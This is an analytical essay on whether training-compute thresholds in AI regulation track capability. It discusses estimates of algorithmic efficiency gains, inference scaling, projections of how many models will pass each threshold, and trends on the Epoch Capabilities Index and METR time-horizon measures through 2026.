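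By the same calculation, the capability score of a "10^25 model" rises by about 0.3 a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-4 scores 1.60, so a model trained with the same compute three years later should score about 2.5. That is the level of Grok 4, which used roughly 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. On the invented benchmark that rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, three years of better methods would add 17 points if they made compute 3 times as effective each year, and 28 points if they made it 6 times as effective. Both gains are larger than the ±11 points of the textbook interval for a forecast at 10^25.

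Even at a single date, developers do not all get the same ability from the same compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that companies may keep their data and methods secret, so a gain at one company may not spread to others. The 2024 estimate treated all developers as equally efficient. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting bias could mean the true rate is as much as nine times slower than estimated.

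### Catching up with an earlier model

Estimates are higher still for catch-up progress, the fall in the minimum compute needed to reach a level of ability that some model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses models from 2023 to 2025 and fits a line, at each level of ability, through those that set a new record for low compute. The median gain across levels is 16× per year, and a weighted average is about 60×. After considering other evidence, MIRI expects about 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

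These lines rest on very few models. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the gain ranges from 2 times a year at one level to 30,000 at another. The line for the 30,000 figure starts with Grok 3, which was trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 46 times the EU threshold and 4.6 times the American one. A commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Without those two models, the weighted average gain fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this and forecast that the compute needed to match one efficient DeepSeek model would fall about 13 times in a year, with an 80% range of roughly 4 to 63.

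A catch-up rate is too high for a typical model at 10^25 FLOP, because it tracks the developers who use the least compute, and they can learn from existing models. It is more relevant to a regulator who worries that a dangerous ability will spread to models below the threshold, because one very efficient model then matters more than the average.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

All the calculations so far assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. When they removed recent improvements from a small model one at a time, they could account for less than a factor of 10.

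They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. One was the Transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, and the other was the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. After subtracting the floor, the loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so the efficiency gain grows as

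C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

With this exponent, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The measured gain was 7.9 times at a high loss and 29 times at a lower one. Most improvements since 2017 hardly changed the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, their estimate is only about 20-fold in total. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain comes from two changes: the switch to Transformers, and the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues'. Much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions could therefore be a few old ones producing larger gains as compute budgets rose.

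The experiments are weak evidence for such a long projection. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and, by the 6ND formula, used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 7.7 orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and 8.7 below the US one. The extrapolation to 2023 budgets covers nearly five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the data at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

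The dispute matters for the worked example because matching an old model with a new recipe means using less compute, where the gain may be smaller. Suppose efficiency at 10^25 FLOP improves 3-fold a year, or 27-fold over three years, and the gain shrinks at lower compute as fast as it did between LSTMs and Transformers. Matching the 2023 model would then take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, instead of the 4 × 10^23 needed if the gain were the same at every scale. With 6-fold annual improvement, it would take 2 × 10^23 instead of 5 × 10^22. This is only an illustration, since Transformers replaced LSTMs well before 2023 and newer improvements may behave differently. Ho and colleagues suspect that efficiency could improve faster at 10^25 than at 10^21 FLOP, but did not have enough data to check.

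Scale dependence also affects projections. If past efficiency gains came largely from growing compute budgets, a pause in compute growth would slow them, so a forecaster should not extrapolate them independently of compute. The rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

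Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and replaces the usual assumption, that ability is proportional to A × T, with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is ability, A is the quality of the available methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until compute increases. But the same work suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement, and past experience would be a poor guide to the results. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against projecting past gains forward.

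Epoch AI gives more weight to better data, partly because models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment comparing data and model designs from 2019 with more recent ones. It reports that, on a naive reading of the result, better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. If so, models could keep improving on fixed compute budgets. Under either explanation, the ability of a 10^25 FLOP model changes over time. The explanations differ on how quickly it changes and whether it would stop changing if compute stopped growing.

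### Distillation and compute spent on answering

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the compute. The compute listed for a distilled model usually leaves out the larger model's compute, as with Microsoft's Phi models, which makes the small model look more efficient than it is. Distillation spreads abilities to smaller models but does little to extend the frontier, because developers have to train the larger model first. Post-training can raise a model's ability with little extra compute, as it did for GPT-5. Estimates usually equate the gain from a single technique with that from 5 to 30 times more training compute.

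Inference compute, the computation a finished model performs when it answers, does not appear in the training total at all. A model can use more of it by reasoning at greater length or by making many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the system of training-compute thresholds, and gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

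In his illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which he rounds up. The factor of 0.7 comes from earlier work in which one order of magnitude of inference compute was often worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pre-training compute. Over four orders of magnitude, that range gives an equivalent training compute between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

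The earlier results describe modest changes around the usual amount of inference, but the illustration works only if the exchange rate holds across a factor of 10,000. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau that more inference can't pass, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. As evidence that plateaus now come at higher levels of compute, he notes that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Those are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show that one model can turn the whole increase into better answers.

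Extra inference compute helps most with mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps or has answers a computer can check. It may let a model match one trained with 10^27 FLOP at proving theorems without making it any better at recalling facts. Cost is another limit, since an answer that normally costs one cent would cost $100 with 10,000 times the compute. A user might still pay that for a few important problems, and answers to those could be enough to cause harm.

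Ord's conclusion does not need such a large increase, however. With 100 times the inference compute, the rule makes the 10^24 model equivalent to one trained with 2.5 × 10^25, and even an exchange rate of 0.5 brings it to the EU threshold. The figure of 10^27 is speculative, but it is fairly safe to say that a model below a threshold can perform like one above it on some tasks. Ansari gives a similar example with 10^24 in place of 10^26, and notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one imposed any duty tied to inference.

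### A filter and a forecast

Hooker uses the same facts to criticize compute thresholds. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds overlook how people use a model after training. Gupta, Walker and colleagues go further in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), writing that the legal figures "have no basis in outcomes or technical reality."

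Some of their evidence is weaker than that. They report that image classifiers became more accurate in under a year while the operations required fell by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. Nobody could train such a model with so few operations, so these figures are presumably for classifying one image and are weak evidence about training. Their point about specialised models is better supported. On a test of outlining objects in pictures, a specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 and a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4, so a threshold on size or compute would miss the stronger model.

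Defenders such as Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only an initial filter. Ansari, who shares many of Hooker's concerns, also concludes that training compute remains useful for a first screening but is not enough on its own.

This is a good defence of the legal use. Suppose a regulator receives notice of two models, both trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one in 2023 and one in 2026. The regulator can test both, find that the newer one is much more capable, and treat them differently. The threshold is useful even though it does not distinguish between them, as long as models above it are more often worth testing than models below it.

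A forecaster has no such second step. Someone who predicts that a future model will have some ability because it will pass 10^26 FLOP is treating compute as a measurement of that ability, and no later test corrects the prediction before people act on it. The defence of thresholds as filters therefore does not support this kind of forecast. Defending thresholds this way even means accepting the main objection, since regulators would not need to test the models if compute already showed what they could do.

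A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse filter over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) favours regulating AI through compute, but accepts that better hardware and software will weaken many such measures by making a given level of ability cheaper to reach. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) says that any fixed threshold will capture more models every year, which could strain the authorities that have to monitor them. An old threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer remarkable and still miss a small model with an ability that worried lawmakers when they set the threshold.

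### Alternatives to a fixed figure

The simplest repair is to review the EU figure regularly, as Erben and colleagues proposed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that they also recommended raising it to 10^26. Whether the figure should go up or down depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it has to rise with the largest training runs. With fivefold annual growth in those runs, a threshold of 10^25 in 2023 would have reached about 10^27 by 2026. If it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. With efficiency tripling each year, the same threshold would have fallen to about 4 × 10^23 by 2026. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

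A threshold in effective compute would make the second kind of adjustment automatic, and Heim and Koessler call effective compute "highly promising". But it is hard to measure. Estimates of the yearly gain run from 1 to 50, so a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree by orders of magnitude about the same training run. Actual training compute can be measured with much less error, and developers already have the records.

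A relative threshold could instead cover every model trained with, say, at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If the largest run were Grok 4's, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than was used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B. The threshold would rise as the largest run grew, without new legislation, but regulators would need compute figures that many developers keep secret, and one company's training run could change the legal status of another company's model. A forecaster could use a relative threshold to judge how a model ranks in training compute, but not how capable it is.

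Ord suggests a two-tier rule to account for inference. It would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if post-training has prepared them to benefit from heavy inference. He admits that this rule is more complicated and its boundaries are less clear. Counting the inference itself would be harder still, because the same model would pass the threshold for one user and not for another.

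Measuring ability directly avoids these conversions. Ho and colleagues' score uses neither compute nor release dates, so two models with the same training compute can get different scores. But a single score can obscure how well a model does at the ability that matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Like the index that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, the score can be calculated only once there is a model to test.

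Forecasters can still use compute as an input to predictions made before training if they state what else they are holding fixed. For example, later results could confirm or refute the claim that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2027, with current methods and a stated limit on inference, will score at least 80% on a particular benchmark. If the claim specified only the compute figure, a forecaster could excuse a wrong prediction by pointing to a change in methods.

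## Forecasts over calendar time

Many forecasters plot a quantity against models' release dates instead of their training compute, fit a curve, and extend it to 2027 or 2030. The quantity may be the number of models above a compute threshold, a combined benchmark score, or the length of task that the best models can complete. A chart by date can include nearly every model, because release dates are public, while many developers keep training compute secret.

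### How many models will pass each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from April 2025, forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of each year to 2028. The researchers did not simply extend past counts. They estimated how much compute will be available and divided it among models of different sizes:

1. They projected the total compute used for AI. Records of notable models suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while an analysis by Dean, based on chip supply and the share of chips used for AI, gave 3.4 times. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which works out at about 4.1 times a year, and added random variation.
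2. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users, running experiments and other work.
3. They assumed that the largest model each year takes between about 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They split the training compute by model size, following past proportions. In 2023, models within one order of magnitude of the largest took 90% of it.
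5. They drew models at random in each size range until they had spent that range's compute, then counted the models above each threshold.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median count and, in brackets, the 90% interval.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
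| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The data for the fit ended in 2023, when the largest model was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude above the EU threshold and 0.3 below the American one, so the last two columns give the number of models larger than any in the data.

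The researchers also ran the simulation for 2020 to 2023, and all 24 actual counts they checked fell within its 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they took the proportions in steps 3 and 4 largely from the same years, and four of the 24 counts were zeros that the simulation was almost certain to match.

### Why the counts speed up

A simplified version of the calculation explains the pattern in the table. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of a year's training compute, near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale. Models within one order of magnitude of it share 90%. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model in this group uses 39% as much compute as the largest. The number of models in the group is then

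0.90 / (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14

Total compute does not appear in the formula. If developers have four times as much compute the next year, every model grows fourfold and about 14 are still within an order of magnitude of the largest. A threshold set relative to the largest run therefore captures a steady number of models each year. In the full simulation, the median is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals run from about 6 to 35. The number is steady because the formula assumes that the proportions stay the same, which would no longer hold if, for example, one company pulled far ahead of the others.

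The number of models above a fixed threshold depends on how far the largest run exceeds it. Each year adds about 14 models for every order of magnitude between the two, because each order of magnitude has a tenth of the total compute of the one above it and its models use a tenth as much each. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the distance increases by 0.6 orders of magnitude, and each year adds about nine more models than the year before. The median forecasts for models above 10^25 FLOP follow much the same pattern, rising by 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total therefore grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

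The result is sensitive to the growth rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that pace instead of 4.1-fold a year, the number of new models released annually would rise by only about six each year.

These forecasts estimate roughly how many models a law would cover. The estimate is rough because the simulation counts some models that will never be on sale in the EU and leaves out modified versions, some of which will count as separate models. The simulation uses no benchmark scores, so its counts would be the same however capable models above 10^26 FLOP turned out to be. It can therefore help a regulator decide how many staff to hire, but not what dangers to expect.

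### Epoch AI's projection and the record so far

Epoch AI published a projection a month later. It first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the number of notable models released each year grows by 18% annually, and that their compute is distributed relative to the largest run as it was in the past. The median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

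Epoch AI also modeled a lower and a higher scenario. In the median scenario, the cost of the largest training cluster rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion by 2030. In the lower scenario, it levels off at $30 billion, only three models a year come near the largest run, and 61 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030. In the higher, "aggressive" scenario, it reaches $1 trillion, many more developers train at that scale, and 528 models pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had assumed higher spending in the median and aggressive scenarios, but reduced it after finding that the training runs would need too much electricity.

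The two projections are close at first but then diverge. For the end of 2026, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP, compared with Epoch AI's 30. A year later, the medians are 47 and about 80. The early agreement provides limited support for either projection because both groups used Epoch AI's database.

Epoch AI backtested a simpler version, which extended the trend in training compute without modelling spending. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above each of four thresholds in 2024 with an average error of 5 models. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. About 20 new models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so the method gives only a rough count.

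The forecasts for 2025 have a mixed record. By about the middle of that year, Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which was already within the forecast interval of 32 to 64 for the end of the year. Public estimates by then put only Grok 3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP. Three models would be at the bottom of the forecast interval of 3 to 11 and well below Epoch AI's forecast of 10. Other models may have passed 10^26 later in the year without a published estimate.

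No public count of models exists to check the 2026 forecasts against. GPT-6 Astra is probably above 10^26 FLOP, but one model is little evidence for or against a forecast of 12 to 38 such models. The notifications that providers send to the European Commission could help check the forecast for the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Epoch AI had earlier projected that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok 3 did so slightly later, in February 2025. The small error suggests that growth in the largest runs was fairly predictable over that period. It was harder to predict how many developers would follow xAI past 10^26 FLOP.

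### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Tracking AI capabilities over several years requires a measure that stays useful for that long. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. If some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how the two compare, so models tested on only one of them can be placed on the same scale.

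Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index made only of mathematics problems:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The constant a sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the answers together. The units are arbitrary, so the ECI assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and scores other models relative to them.

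Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the ECI scores of models that set a new record at release. The record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, compared with 6 points a year among earlier models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

The change in slope shows how quickly a date forecast can go wrong. In mid-December 2024, the 90% interval around the line for non-reasoning models ran from about 129 to 139. OpenAI's o1, released that month, scored 143. The same line reaches about 146 in November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 had 174 by then. That gap of about 28 points is larger than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI drew the line afterwards to compare the two periods, not as a forecast, but a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had little else to extend.

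The exact date when the trend changed is uncertain. Epoch AI elsewhere dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight possible curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

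Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Those curves differ little over six months but can differ greatly by 2030. Epoch AI measured errors only up to twelve months ahead, so the tests support a forecast about next year better than one about the end of the decade.

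Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, where a single straight line fitted best. The three measures that sped up cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning. Developers also introduced reasoning models around the same time as they increased their use of reinforcement learning and inference compute, so the data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

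The line for reasoning models has held up reasonably well since Epoch AI fitted it. No model set a record between June and the end of August 2026, while the line rose from 162 to 165. In October, when the line was at 167, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November. That is about 6 points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it, and at the top of the 90% interval. It may be the start of a faster trend, but one record-setting model in twenty should land above such an interval by chance. Small differences mean little because Epoch AI recalculates the index from time to time. Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 points in one version and 153.1 in another.

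### METR's time horizon

A gain of 14 index points has no obvious practical meaning. METR instead measures ability in hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works. Models are often several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

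METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid skilled professionals to try the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which in terms of task length can be written

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve averages quite uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

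METR fits an exponential to the growth of the horizon over time, and found that this matched models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Both are good reasons not to publish a ceiling, but neither is evidence against one, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential.

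Changing the tasks also changed the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, compares METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time with recent growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

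The table extends Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by three years at each of these rates, with working weeks of 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in three years | Horizon in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 times | 190 hours, or 5 working weeks |
| 165 days | 100 times | 530 hours, or 13 working weeks |
| 131 days | 330 times | 1,760 hours, or 44 working weeks |
| 110 days | 1,000 times | 5,300 hours, or over 2.5 working years |

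The highest forecast is 28 times the lowest, although all four rates come from METR's measurements. The rates differ in which tasks METR included and which years the fit covered. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and can no longer grow as quickly as it did from a small base.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

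At a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes grows to 16 hours in about seven months. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, a warning it added in May 2026 with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Every horizon in the table is far above that limit.

The limit follows from how METR calculates the horizon. To find where success drops to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose a model completes 80% of ten-hour tasks and the test set has hardly any longer ones. The formula puts its horizon at 40 hours if β is 1, and at 20 hours if β is 2. Only results on longer tasks could show which is right. Without them, even an existing model's horizon is an extrapolation, and a forecast based on a trend through such points adds a second extrapolation to the first.

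Longer tasks take a lot of work to make because somebody has to spend days on each one to establish the human time. In a progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A flat stretch on a chart of horizons could therefore mean that progress has slowed or that the test doesn't have enough hard tasks.

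### Test tasks and ordinary research

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people timed for the human baseline had little background knowledge of each task. METR warns that models do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

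OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the underlying success rates, for coding agents working on the company's own research tasks.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts these percentages into rough horizons, assuming task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's 131 days. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success on the shorter tasks rose too little for both horizons to grow at the same rate under the formula.

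So whether growth in real research was fast or slow depends on how reliable the agent has to be. Two groups of tasks give little basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well below the shortest tasks in the data, so they indicate only the direction. They are consistent with Naam's complaint about 80% success. The 50% figures don't support the idea that progress has stalled, though they are far below the 16 hours at which METR's own measurements become unreliable.

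An overall horizon also hides differences between kinds of research work. By OpenAI's own estimate, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. The company's researchers may have given agents different tasks in October than in March.

### The case for projecting

Some advocates of projection argue that a regulator that waits until the number of covered models is known for certain will be too late to prepare, because it has to hire and train people before the models arrive. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that a government that underestimates this number may not build enough capacity to enforce its rules.

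They also argue that refusing to project often amounts to assuming no change. A regulator that hires enough staff for the 33 models on Epoch AI's list from 2025 is acting as if there will still be about 33 in 2028, while the median forecast is 165. This is a strong reason not to ignore trends, but a weaker one for relying on a single curve, because a regulator can also plan for a range. For example, it might hire enough people for 100 models, prepare to expand to 300 and check the count every year.

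Recent evidence counts against cautious forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Extrapolating the ECI trend from before reasoning models would also have given a forecast for November 2026 that was 28 points too low.

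Forecasts about benchmarks have repeatedly been too low, but some other forecasts about AI seem to have been too high. Based on public estimates, Epoch AI's projection of 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 looks too high, and Naam's evidence suggests that some forecasts about real research were too. Experts' mistakes may therefore be a reason to widen the range in both directions instead of raising all forecasts.

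A better way to justify a projection is to examine what the trend would need in order to continue. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated the compute, electricity and data that training would need up to 2030, looked for bottlenecks, and judged that each could probably be overcome. This is more informative than extending a line of scores, because other people can check the supply of power stations and chips. In Epoch AI's count projection, for example, training alone would need about 50 gigawatts in 2030 in the median scenario, up from 1 gigawatt in 2026. If the construction of power stations falls far behind, forecasters will know years before 2030 that the projection is unlikely to hold.

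Even with enough inputs, it is uncertain how capable the resulting models will be. A capability trend over calendar time combines the effects of training compute, better methods, inference compute and spending, and the mix has changed. Grok 3 and Grok 4 have almost the same estimated training compute, 1.7 orders of magnitude above the EU threshold and 0.7 above the American one, but they score 139 and 147 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-4.5 scored 138, although GPT-5 probably used less training compute.

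A date trend that combines several causes can be more stable than any one of them, since developers can put more effort into post-training when larger training runs become too expensive. But the trend is hard to use once one cause stops growing, because a chart by date doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trend of 14 points a year consists of 5 from training compute and 9 from everything else. If training compute stopped growing, the trend would fall to 9 points a year, or lower if some of the better methods need larger training runs. If the split were 10 and 4, the chart would show the same straight line up to that point, but the trend would then fall to 4.

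For the same reason, nobody can infer the ability of a 10^26 FLOP model from a trend over calendar time. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. This forecast is for the best models at that date, which may have used much more than 10^26 FLOP, or less training compute and better methods.
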